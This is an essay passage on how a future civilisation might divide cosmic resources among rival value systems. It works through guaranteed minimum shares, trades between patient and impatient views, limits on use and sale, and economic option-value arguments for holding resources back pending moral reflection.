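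A patient value system can also compensate an impatient one. Suppose each of the five systems has a claim to 20% of resources, due in 100 years. A discounts the future at 3% a year and D does not discount it at all. D arranges for A to receive 1% now, deducted from D's own claim, and in return A gives D its entire 20% claim.

| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | Fully satisfied in 100 years, worth about 5% as much to A as being satisfied now | 20% in 100 years |
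| Exchange | Fully satisfied now | 39% in 100 years |

D nearly doubles its share because A is satiable, and A gains because it is impatient. If B and C make the same bargain, and D and E divide the purchases equally, D and E end up with 48.5% each, the same as if everyone had divided the resources and traded immediately. D and E could also pool their 97% and keep waiting to learn which of them is right.

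But A might accept too little. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share, up to 1%, it would accept as little as 0.05% today. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes preventing bad sales by making shares in space inalienable, like pension rights that the holder cannot sign away. But this would also rule out good exchanges. Requiring that A receive at least 1% would protect it and still leave D with an excellent deal.

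D would also need to offer A something it can use soon, which rules out distant galaxies. A fifth of the Sun's output, shared among 8 billion people, would give each of them hundreds of times the power that all of humanity controls today. D would give up only a fifth of the output of one star out of 10²¹. D should supply the energy without handing over control of the equipment, because anyone who dominated the solar system could ignore the rest of the agreement.

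In a very long exchange, one side can cheat without the other finding out for a long time. In an example from Forethought, Earl keeps his side of a bargain with Andy for two million years before he learns that Andy has cheated. Paying at once avoids this problem, because D pays today and A only has to transfer a claim on the same day.

Compensation by exchange also discourages people from exaggerating their losses. If a custodian gave early payments to everyone who claimed to be impatient, D and E would claim it too. But neither would give up 20% in a century to get 1% now.

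## Setting guaranteed minimum shares

Supporters of a value system that would lose by waiting may still agree to wait if they are guaranteed a large enough share. But galaxies set aside for guarantees cannot go to whichever view turns out to be right. A designer therefore has to choose the size of each guarantee carefully, and then decide what its holder may do with the share.

### The share formula

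Suppose value system *i* has a floor share *f*ᵢ, expressed as a fraction of all resources, and the scheme keeps a fraction *R* in reserve. Later, by whatever method the scheme uses, *i* receives a part *r*ᵢ of the residual. These parts add up to 1. If Σ*f* is the sum of all the floors, then

share of *i* = *f*ᵢ + (1 − Σ*f* − *R*) × *r*ᵢ

In the five-system example, floors of 1% each for the satiable systems A, B and C leave a residual of 97%. If the linear systems D and E later split it evenly, they get 48.5% each. A reserve of 10% would cut each of their shares to 43.5%. If all five systems had floors of 20%, there would be no residual, and D and E could not get more than 20% each without trade.

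Raising A's floor by one point takes a point out of the residual, and the others lose in proportion to what they would have won. If all *n* systems have the same floor, raising it by a point gives each system one point and takes away *n* × *r*ᵢ points. A system therefore gains if *r*ᵢ, its expected share of the residual, is less than 1/*n*, or 20% when there are five systems. Supporters of unpopular views should prefer high floors, while supporters of the favourites should prefer low ones. Agreement is probably easiest while nobody knows which views are the favourites, so there is reason to settle the floors early even if everything else waits.

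A floor protects D and E against a bad decision later. Suppose each has a floor of *g*, and one of them gets the whole residual. If the right one gets it with probability *p*, its average share is *g* + (97% − 2*g*) × *p*.

| Floor for D and for E | Right system's average share if *p* = 60% | If *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 29.1% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 33.1% |
| 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

A 10% floor lowers the right system's average share by two percentage points if the later decision is fairly reliable and raises it by four if a faction has captured the process. If only average shares matter, floors for linear systems are worthwhile only when the decision is likely to be worse than a coin toss. A cautious designer might still want them, to avoid any chance that the right system ends up with nothing.

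### Counting people or weighing credences

The simplest rule gives every living person the same floor, and a value system's floor is the sum of its members' floors. Nobody has to decide which views are respectable or how many there are. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario, ends with a similar division, in which everyone receives a claim to space. Dividing 10 billion galaxies among 8 billion people would give each person 1.25 galaxies. If only 3% of resources went to floors, each person's floor would still be almost 4 billion stars.

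Views with few supporters get small shares under this rule. Forethought considers futures in which as few as one person in a million accepts the correct moral view and acts on it. Those people would hold 300 of the 300 million galaxies set aside for guaranteed minimum shares. Animals would get nothing, and neither would digital minds unless the scheme counted them as people.

A rare view might do better if its floor depended on how likely it is to be right. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a rule of this kind for a single undecided person. J plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence, or degree of belief, in a moral theory that favours global health charities, and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations from climate change. Lloyd thinks she should split her donations 60/40. He models each theory as a person who owns part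 of her budget, in proportion to her credence, and can spend or trade that part. If one owner mainly wants J's working hours and the other mainly wants her money, both can gain by swapping. In the same way, A could start with far more than 1% and sell most of it to D.

Under the leading rival theory, J should choose whatever has the highest moral value on average, weighting each theory by her credence in it. Lloyd supposes that each theory rates a dollar for its preferred cause at five times a dollar for the other. If *h*% of the money goes to health, the average value is 260 + 0.8*h*, which reaches its maximum of 340 when health gets everything. The 60/40 split scores 308, so by this standard J loses about 9% of the value by splitting. But the calculation adds the two theories' values as if they had a common unit. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and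 Plant (2025) point out that two moral theories may share no scale, unlike a gambler's outcomes, which can all be measured in dollars.

Splitting also limits the influence of extreme views. Plant, in the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a donor who is about to save a child from malaria when someone shows that another charity reliably converts people to a certain religion. The donor barely believes in the religion, but according to it, saving a soul is incomparably better than saving a life. The donor should give everything to the second charity if they go by the weighted average, but only a small share under proportional splitting. A cosmic scheme needs similar protection, because any sect could declare that losing a single galaxy would be an infinite loss.

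Lloyd considers the objection that proportional splitting is just a bias. Investors, for example, often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds if their provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, but only a fifth if it offers the reverse. He replies that his intuition about J survives reflection much better than any intuition about investments. Someone who does not share the intuition has less reason to accept the theory, because the theory assumes proportional ownership rather than deriving it.

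A civilisation also has no single set of credences to determine the floors. One solution is to average everyone's credences. If everyone were certain of their own view, each view's floor would be proportional to the number of people who held it. If people are unsure, even a view with no committed supporters can get a floor. For example, a view to which everyone gives 1% credence would receive 1% of whatever goes to floors.

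Basing floors on credence could give people a reason to obstruct moral inquiry, as the Happier Lives Institute essay notes. If further study is likely to lower a philanthropist's confidence in a theory from 60% to 50%, anyone who speaks for that theory has a reason to oppose the study. Fixing the credences on a set date would remove that motive. The floors would then not reflect what people learned later, but the residual could still be adjusted.

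### Bargaining from a no-agreement point

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a version of Nash bargaining that gives theories with more credence more leverage. The outcome depends on what each theory would get if the negotiation failed. Lloyd reports that they mention several possibilities for this: a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence, the worst outcome for every theory by its own standards, or the person making the decision doing nothing.

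Theories inside one person's head do not negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. There is a fact about what governments and churches would do without one, but it may be a poor basis for floors. If the strongest party would seize everything, the weak would get small floors because they are weak. To protect them, a designer would need an artificial no-agreement point, such as the lottery.

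Lloyd objects that the lottery penalises caution. Suppose that, under the health theory in J's case, the value of money is its square root, so that a certain 36% of her budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. Bargaining would then give the theory only about half the budget, although J has 60% credence in it. For satiable systems the penalty is often harmless, since A can accept much less than 20% and still have everything it wants. The penalty is more serious for people who need a large share and cannot bear the risk of getting nothing. The method also fails for theories that give extra weight to the worst outcome of a gamble, because Nash bargaining assumes that everyone judges a gamble by its average value.

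Greaves and Cotton-Barratt themselves tentatively preferred the weighted average in 2019. In the later journal version, they leave open which approach is better.

### Giving each view what satisfies it

The way to satisfy most value systems with the fewest resources is to give each satiable one just enough. Forethought recommends something like this, because a small fraction of all resources could bring about a near-best future on many views at once. In the five-system example, this takes 3% of resources.

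The rule works less well if one satiable system needs a large share. Suppose C needs 30% of resources and its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share up to that point. A floor of 1% would give C only a thirtieth of what it wants. Satisfying it fully would raise the total of the floors to 32% and cut D and E from 48.5% to 34% each. With four systems like C, the floors would total more than 100%. C would also get more than a fifth of the universe just because it is harder to satisfy, and A would have a reason to claim that it needed 30% too.

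Each satiable system could be guaranteed the amount that satisfies it or its equal share, whichever is smaller, so that the floors never exceed the total. A and B would still get 1%, and C would get 20%. C would then be two-thirds satisfied and could still win more from the residual.

Bargaining gives another answer. Suppose that if talks fail, a lottery hands everything to one of the five. C values its one-in-five chance as much as a certain 6% share, while D and E each value theirs as much as a certain 20%. After A and B take 1% each, 98% is left. Giving C, D and E their fallback values uses 46 points, and dividing the other 52 equally among them brings C to about 23% and D and E to about 37% each.

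| Rule | A and B (each) | C | D and E (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fifths, no trade | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Full satisfaction for A, B and C | 1% | 30% | 34% |
| Full satisfaction, capped at one fifth | 1% | 20% | 39% |
| Bargaining from a lottery | 1% | 23% | 37% |

The table assumes that D and E split any residual evenly. The cap and the lottery give fairly similar results, but the cap is much easier to explain and check because nobody has to measure how C feels about risk.

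Floors may also achieve little if their holders spend them working against each other. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, one adds as many births as the other prevents. Both theories imply that spending it all on malaria nets would be better. In the same way, people with one set of values could spend their floor on creating new people while people with another paid settlers to have fewer children. The two groups would do better to pool their floors for a purpose that both rate second best.

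### Near places and distant places

Many people care about particular places, but percentage shares do not distinguish one galaxy from another. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, describes a future in which space is divided into shells around Earth. The inner shells serve "mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties at weekends, which can be satisfied with few resources, provided they are close to home. The outer shells serve "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, for which more resources are always better and their location does not matter. The innermost shell is Earth as it is now, without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Shells further out contain much longer lives and virtual worlds, and the outermost may contain nothing conscious.

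Both sides can gain a great deal from such a division. In the essay's example, having all the nearby resources is worth 100 points by mundane values, and having all the distant ones is worth one point. By exotic values, the scores are reversed. Splitting everything equally gives each side 50.5 points, while giving the nearby resources to the mundane side and the distant ones to the exotic side gives each 100.

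Galaxies in the Local Group would also never recede out of reach, so the holder of a floor there could wait indefinitely. But the group has only 55 galaxies, so A, B and C could not each have 1% of the universe there. Each would have to swap its 100 million galaxies for a few in the Local Group, which should be acceptable to anyone who needs only one galaxy.

Stating a floor as a number of galaxies also protects its holder if the total turns out to be small. The essay cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which alien civilisations also expand and humanity ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A guarantee of one galaxy would be safe in that case, but a guarantee of 100 million would be impossible to honour.

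The essay rejects the alternative of dividing by time, in which mundane values would control everything for the first million years and exotic values would take over after that. Earth's inhabitants would eventually be told that their time was over and they had to make way. People who want few resources can still care what happens to their descendants and their sacred sites, so their guaranteed minimum should not expire.

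The essay puts the chance of such a future at only about 5%, by multiplying guesses of 75%, 50%, 45% and 30% for four premises. Some readers complained that it works backwards from an attractive ending and never shows how rival powers would reach it. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it matters less for a design that people could choose to adopt.

A more serious difficulty is that some ideals cannot be realized in the same place. One person may see wild nature as mass suffering, another may find a world managed by AI unbearable, and both may care about Earth in particular. Some people would mourn if the Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Offering either side more galaxies would not help, because both care about what happens in that particular place.

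Dividing a place of this kind can be worse than leaving it alone. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. On one moral theory the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe, so the best shaft to block depends on the theory. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals. Blocking neither would save six giraffes and twelve canaries, which is 90% as good as the best option on both theories. For a contested site on Earth, a similar compromise might be to ban all rebuilding and demolition.

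### Splitting and copying

If each view gets an equal floor, a view can increase its total share by splitting into several. Five views with equal claims get 20% each. If one of them, A, splits into six sects, there are ten views, and A's sects hold 60% between them. Even with fixed floors of 1%, the sects would collect 6% instead of 1%. This repeats the investors' mistake of letting the number of labels determine how the money is divided.

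Floors that depend on credence or membership avoid the problem. If J's 60% theory turns out to have two versions with 30% each, the two versions still receive 60% of her budget in total. Under the satisfaction rule, a designer could require sects to divide the original floor among themselves. Satiable sects would lose little, since six sects sharing 1% would still have more than 16 million galaxies each.

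Counting people has a different weakness, because in future people may be able to copy themselves. Someone who doubled the number of their copies every month would outnumber the present human population in less than three years. If every copy received a guaranteed minimum share, the copies would together hold more than half of all the claims. Having many children and raising them to agree with you would have the same effect more slowly.

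The obvious remedy is to limit the guaranteed floors to a register of everyone alive on a certain date, preferably one before anybody knew about the scheme. Copies would share the original's floor. But copies can become plainly different people, and anyone born after the date could reasonably object to having no claim. The scheme could set aside a separate, fixed pool for later arrivals. Copying might then get someone a larger share of that pool, but it could not reduce the floors of people on the register.

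### Threats and limits on use

A floor gives its holder secure resources that it could use to make threats. On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones or are easier to produce, so Forethought warns that a small fraction of resources could do enormous damage. Suppose that, by D's standards, a galaxy full of misery is 100 times as bad as a well-used galaxy is good. A hostile value system could then cancel out all the good D might do with the whole universe by misusing 1% of it, and D would give up almost anything to prevent this. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought has not looked deeply into the problem, and there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use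 them.

Restricting what holders may do with their guaranteed minimum shares seems safer than confiscating the shares of people who make threats, because a group that cannot create misery has less to threaten with. If a custodian could confiscate the shares, they would hardly be guaranteed, and rivals would have a strong incentive to accuse each other of making threats.

*AI 2040* has rules against slavery and torture. The AI Futures Project concedes that advanced AI might need to think for some time about exactly what the rules forbid. Someone would have to decide what counts as a bad experience, and whether to permit one that is necessary for a very good life. Slavery is also hard to define. Forethought imagines digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain, and it is unclear whether a ban on slavery would cover them.

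In the online discussion of the scenario, the commenter UmamiCuboid argued that such rules are nowhere near sufficient, because religious fundamentalists and other fanatics could waste large parts of the universe without breaking them. A defender of the plan replied that it could include a right to leave, and that settlers would probably not stay dogmatic in the same way for more than a couple of thousand years. Wei Dai, another participant, answered that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others would imitate them to prove their loyalty. Wei Dai's answer seems stronger, given how well AI might preserve a regime's aims. But a floor would offer little protection if its holders could use it only in ways that outsiders approved of. Guaranteeing minimum shares therefore means accepting some waste, though floors of 1% would keep it small.

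Another commenter asked why AI systems able to define torture could not settle the rest of ethics before anyone negotiated a division of resources. A co-author of the scenario replied that perhaps they could, but agreed that AI may not become good at philosophy by default. A ban on torture need not wait for AI to settle ethics, since it could start with undisputed cases.

According to Forethought, a universal code of this kind could block moral progress if it forbids too much and is hard to change. If it forbids too little, people will find ways around it, and if it is too easy to change, they will rewrite it. Forethought would confine strict enforcement to harms on a galactic scale and otherwise leave settlers to govern themselves. But a 1% floor contains 100 million galaxies, so even if settlers broke the rules in only one galaxy in a million, there would be violations in 100 galaxies.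 These could be hard to spot, because a computer running blissful minds probably looks much the same from space as one running any other kind of mind.

### Should floors be saleable?

If people can sell their guaranteed minimum shares, those who have no use for a galaxy can trade it for something they want. If the five systems each started with a fifth of the resources, banning sales would leave 57% of the total with systems that cannot use them. But people may sell too cheaply, and their descendants could not get the galaxies back.

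*AI 2040* allows sales, and its supplement on space governance suggests a waiting period first, which it admits is somewhat paternalistic. The LessWrong reply to the scenario's ending would prohibit all transfers, including loans against a share and thousand-year leases. Its main argument is that people can use resources to live longer. If a thousand galaxies can keep someone alive a thousand times longer than one can, selling a galaxy is more like selling part of one's future than selling a luxury, and the law already forbids people from selling themselves into slavery. The reply also doubts that unsold galaxies would lie idle, since almost anyone could find some use for one, though D and E would consider most of those uses worthless.

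UmamiCuboid doubts that many people would sell. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Some holders might also want to keep their galaxies, for example to be worshipped there. By a rough calculation, if the world's billionaires spent their entire $16 trillion on 8 billion equal claims, they could pay $2,000 for each. Most people in rich countries would probably refuse to sell more than a galaxy for that, but someone who needed medicine might accept. The poorest people would therefore probably sell, and everyone else would keep their claims.

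The LessWrong reply compares letting people sell their floors freely to the Russian vouchers that most people quickly sold for very little. The comparison is useful but leaves out other ways in which ownership became concentrated. From late 1992, Russian citizens received vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. But the rules also let managers and workers buy a majority of the shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, after the voucher programme had ended. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the insider purchases or the auctions. Similarly, making floors inalienable will not prevent a few people from ending up with nearly everything if insiders can take control of the residual.

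A waiting period would give people time to find out what their claims were worth. It would have to cover promises to sell later as well as immediate sales, or buyers would sign up poor holders on the first day. It would also delay help for the people who most need it now, and some of them might die before the waiting period ended.

A partial ban on sales would preserve more of the gains from trade than a total ban. Suppose each person holds one galaxy of 100 billion stars and may sell all but a million of them. The ban would cover only 0.001% of the galaxy, and even someone who made a terrible bargain would keep a million stars. A person who wanted to keep the whole galaxy in order to live as long as possible could refuse to sell.

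## Deciding how much to hold back

Guaranteeing 1% to each of the satiable systems A, B and C leaves 97% of the resources. A designer could divide all of that between D and E now, hold all of it until people know more, or divide some and hold the rest. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for developing wild land and later for building factories. Their results often favour waiting, but they don't support a general rule of dividing some now and holding the rest.

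### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a tract of wild land and preserving it, when development is irreversible and the future benefits are uncertain. If the owner will learn more about those benefits later, preserving the land for now has an extra advantage, because the owner can still choose either use then. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion. Later writers use both that name and the shorter "option value".

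The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), the result is that a rational person who expects to learn more before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The choices people made in the paper's experiment strongly supported this.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical example. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of maize in a remote part of Mexico, and breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop. Developing the land had expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, against only $0.8 billion for preserving it. But there was a small chance that the plant would be worth nearly $7 billion, so the option value came to $328 million. Development would be right only if its immediate benefits exceeded those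 of preservation by more than this option value.

The same reasoning applies to a galaxy. Suppose someone can use it irreversibly today as a favoured view recommends. This is worth 100 if the view is right, which has a 60% chance, and nothing otherwise. Alternatively, everyone can wait, with a 10% chance of losing the galaxy. If they learn in the meantime which view is right, they can use the galaxy accordingly and get the full 100.

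| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Use the galaxy now | 0.6 × 100 | 60 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 | 54 |
| Wait and learn which view is right | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |

The option value is 90 − 54 = 36. It can never be negative, since people can always ignore what they learn. But the advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 30 here, can be negative. If the chance of losing the galaxy were 50%, waiting and learning would be worth 50 and waiting without learning 30. The option value would still be 20, but using the galaxy now would be worth 10 more than waiting and learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accuse a critic of confusing these two quantities, and stress that Arrow and Fisher never meant irreversibility to rule out acting.

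The break-even risk in this example is 40%, because a 60% chance of keeping the galaxy and using it well is worth the same as using it now. An agreement with a 1% annual chance of collapse would reach a cumulative risk of 40% after about 51 years, and one with a 0.1% annual chance would reach it after about 510.

All this assumes that nobody can recover a galaxy after using it wrongly. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats it as a matter of degree. If the early users kept the galaxy safe and had to return whatever they had not consumed, acting now would be worth 60 plus 40% of the amount recovered. This would equal the value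 of waiting if three-quarters of the galaxy was left when the answer came. A custodian could therefore justify releasing more resources early if the users consumed them slowly and could not refuse to return the rest.

### Options on factories

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies, by analogy with financial options. A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory has a similar option. Once it builds, it has used up the option and cannot get its money back if the market collapses.

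*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now gives an average profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives $386, even after the loss of a year's sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake, and the company should build at once.

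Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two theories are equivalent, because the ability to postpone a decision is valuable only if people learn while they wait, and what they learn is valuable only if they can still act on it. But the two measures of option value can differ. Arrow and Fisher's measure compares waiting with and without learning, which gives 36 for the galaxy. Pindyck's compares waiting with building immediately. For the galaxy, this gives 30, because someone who expected to learn nothing would use it immediately and get 60. Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal only if waiting is the better choice with or without new information. A designer should use 30, since it already subtracts the value lost by waiting.

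### Why a mixture needs a special reason

With many galaxies, a designer can commit a fraction *c* now and hold the rest. Suppose D and E split the committed part evenly, so that whichever of them is right gets half of it. The agreement to hold the rest survives with probability *q*. If it does, people later make a good but imperfect decision, and the right view gets 0.9 of every held unit. If the agreement collapses, the right view gets only 0.1. These numbers are invented, and they leave aside the floors for A, B and C. The right view's average share is

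V(*c*) = 0.5*c* + (1 − *c*)(0.1 + 0.8*q*)

A held unit is worth more than a committed one if *q* is above 50%. If *q* does not depend on *c*, the same comparison applies to every unit, so whatever is best for the first galaxy is best for all of them, and a mixture is never better than both extremes. At *q* = 80%, the average falls steadily from 0.74 when the designer holds everything to 0.5 when the designer commits everything. At *q* = 30%, it rises steadily from 0.34 to 0.5. At exactly 50%, every choice gives 0.5.

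Fisher and Hanemann find the same pattern for wild land. They assume that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best first step is to develop either the whole tract or none of it.

Uncertainty about *q* does not help justify a mixture either. If *q* is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, only the average of 60% enters the formula. A held unit is then worth 0.58, so the designer should hold everything. Splitting would make the outcome less variable but also worse on average.

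### Buying loyalty

A mixture can be much better than either extreme if early shares make the agreement more secure. Suppose *q* is 50% when the designer commits nothing, rises evenly to 95% as the commitment grows to 20%, and then stays there.

| Fraction committed | *q* fixed at 30% | *q* fixed at 80% | *q* rises with early shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.356 | 0.716 | 0.662 |
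| 20% | 0.372 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Committing a fifth of the resources gives the right view 0.788 on average, compared with 0.5 from committing all or none of them. The designer should stop at a fifth, because any further unit would be worth 0.5 if committed and 0.86 if held.

This result depends on how fragile the agreement was without early shares. If it had an 80% chance of surviving without them, committing a fifth would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance above 87.5%. If it already had a 95% chance, committing a fifth would be a mistake even if it made survival certain. A smaller commitment doesn't need to raise the chance as much. If the chance of survival is 80%, committing 1% is worthwhile if it adds about 0.3 percentage points.

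Nobody knows whether early shares would have a similar effect. Forethought cites one relevant precedent, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is some evidence that parties will join a scheme before all its terms are settled, but it doesn't show that early payments keep them loyal.

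Handing over shares early might even make the agreement less likely to survive. A party that already has its share has less to gain from the agreement and more resources to fight with. It would keep to the agreement mainly if it expected to lose its share in a collapse or to receive more by complying. If handing over a fifth early reduced the agreement's chance of survival from 95% to 80%, the right view's average share would drop from 0.86 to 0.69. A designer therefore has reason to hand over early shares in a form that can't be used to seize the rest.

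### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

A mixture can also be best if the first resources given to a view do more good than later ones. The Happier Lives Institute gives the example of a total utilitarian who has no doubts about morality but still splits their money, funding AI safety until the cheapest opportunities run out and then helping the poor.

Suppose the value of resources to the right view is the square root of its share, so that a share four times as large is only twice as good. The designer splits the committed part evenly between D and E as before, but either all or none of the part held back later goes to the right view.

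| Chance that the right view gets the held part | Best fraction to commit | Value of the best mixture | Value of holding everything | Value of committing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 31% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The best fraction to commit shrinks quickly as waiting becomes more reliable. Committing only part also gains very little unless committing everything and committing nothing are about equally good. Diminishing returns are therefore a weaker reason to commit only part than loyalty could be.

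They also have little bearing on the 97%. D and E are linear, with no diminishing returns, and the floors have already fully satisfied A, B and C. The table is more relevant to a designer who dislikes risk and would accept a lower average to avoid the chance that the right view gets nothing. Forethought appeals to a similar preference when it argues that the United States should strongly prefer a guaranteed four-fifths of the gains from superintelligence to an 80% chance of all of them. The two options are equally good under a linear value system, so whether the designer should be cautious in promoting such a system is itself a moral question.

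Once returns diminish, expecting to learn more is not always a reason to commit less. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop any fraction of the land. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect that Henry described holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails for people who are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. Someone who badly needs resources now may reasonably take them even when better information is coming.

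### Different parties, different choices

A mixture can arise even if no party wants one. Suppose the supporters of D and the supporters of E each control half of the resources, and both groups want them to go to whichever view is right. D's supporters think the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving, while E's supporters think it has a 30% chance. By the formula above, a held unit is worth 0.82 to D's supporters and 0.34 to E's. D's supporters will hold their entire half and E's supporters will commit theirs, so the civilisation as a whole commits 50%.

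Differences in patience can have the same effect, as when A sold D a large claim for a small early payment. In such cases the designer can let each party choose its own fraction instead of calculating a best one, provided that withdrawals do not endanger what the others leave behind. E's supporters, for example, might cause the collapse they fear by withdrawing half of the resources.

### No market price

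The financial analogy has several weaknesses, starting with the lack of a market. Pindyck shows that investors can work out the price of an option from other prices. Suppose an investor holds the option to build the widget factory and also sells 8.5 borrowed widgets, which must be bought back next year. If the price rises to $150, the option is worth $850 and buying back the widgets costs $1,275. If it falls to $50, the option is worth nothing and buying them back costs $425. The investor owes a net $425 either way. Since this combination carries no risk, it must earn the same return as any other safe investment, which is possible only if the option is worth $386 today.

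The method requires a traded asset whose price moves with whatever is uncertain, but no asset becomes more valuable if total utilitarianism turns out to be true. Pindyck notes that when there is no such asset, one can compare the average results of acting and waiting. This comparison gives the same $386 for the factory, and the galaxy example uses it too.

But the answer depends on whose probabilities the designer uses. Someone who is 60% sure of the favoured view should accept up to a 40% risk of losing the galaxy in order to learn more. Someone who is 90% sure should accept at most 10%, and someone who is certain should accept none. The parties could therefore agree on how secure a moratorium is and still disagree about whether to have one. The most dogmatic would be the most eager to commit, and a designer who gave in to them would reward overconfidence.

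### Moral learning may not arrive

The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that option value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A company that waits a year will certainly learn next year's widget price, but a long reflection could last for centuries and still give the wrong answer or none.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, calculate how quickly moral learning loses value as it becomes less reliable. They imagine the head of a foundation choosing between buying malaria nets and campaigning to get hens out of cages. She has only 1% credence that the hens' conditions matter, but if they do, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets. Finding out for certain would be worth 27% of her budget. If the weight of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, studying it is worth 18.5% of her budget,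 and if it is right 75% of the time, only 2.9%. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

The galaxy example has a similar threshold. Suppose reflection identifies the right view with some fixed reliability, whichever view that is.

| Reliability of reflection | Value of waiting, with a 10% risk of loss | Break-even risk of loss |
|---|---|---|
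| 100% | 90 | 40% |
| 90% | 81 | 33% |
| 75% | 67.5 | 20% |
| 70% | 63 | 14% |
| 60% or less | 54 | None |

Using the galaxy now is worth 60, so with a 10% risk of loss, waiting is better only if reflection is right more than two-thirds of the time. If reflection is right 60% of the time or less, it could not change the decision, because people should stick with the favoured view even if reflection went against it. Improving the quality of reflection could therefore matter as much as making the agreement safer. At the same 10% risk, raising reliability from 75% to 90% adds 13.5 points, while removing the risk at 75% reliability adds 7.5.

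### Refusing to learn

Even perfectly reliable moral information can seem not worth having to the people who would receive it. In an example from *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021), Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or swap it for a coin toss that yields 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She gives equal credence to two rules for valuing the toss. One rule uses the average payoff, which is 48, so she should take the toss. The other is more cautious and counts a 50% chance of winning as only 25%, which makes the toss worth 24, so she should keep the sticker. An oracle offers to tell her which rule is correct.

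Surprisingly, she should not ask under either rule. If she asks, she will either toss the coin or keep the sticker, depending on the answer. That prospect is worth 40 by the average rule and 22 by the cautious one, which is less than simply tossing the coin is worth by either rule. By each rule, she loses if the oracle persuades her to follow the other. A well-known theorem shows that information never hurts someone who goes by averages, but it applies only to people who are certain to keep doing so.

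Russell considers having Rita consult each rule only about the cases in which that rule is correct, which would make it rational for her to ask. Asking is then worth 40, the average of 48 and 32, while tossing the coin is worth 36. But as long as the cautious rule might be correct, anyone who always wants answers of this kind will sometimes have to refuse ordinary factual information, such as how a coin has landed. Russell finds this conflict puzzling and does not resolve it.

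D's supporters could be in Rita's position. If a long reflection converts them to E's view, their resources will go to something they now consider worthless, even if E is right. They might sensibly ask for some of their share before the reflection starts. A designer who wants the resources to go to the right view can disagree, but should not expect them to see learning as obviously valuable.

### The later chooser may want something else

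A company that waits a year to build a factory will still want to make money when the year ends. But the decision about the held galaxies may fall to the descendants of those who agreed to wait, to AI systems, or to a faction that has taken over the process, and they may not use the option for the purpose that made it worth keeping.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes the argument that humanity should survive for now, even if the future might be bad, because it can always choose extinction later. According to the essay, people in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and act on the result, so the option is least likely to work in the futures where it would be most useful.

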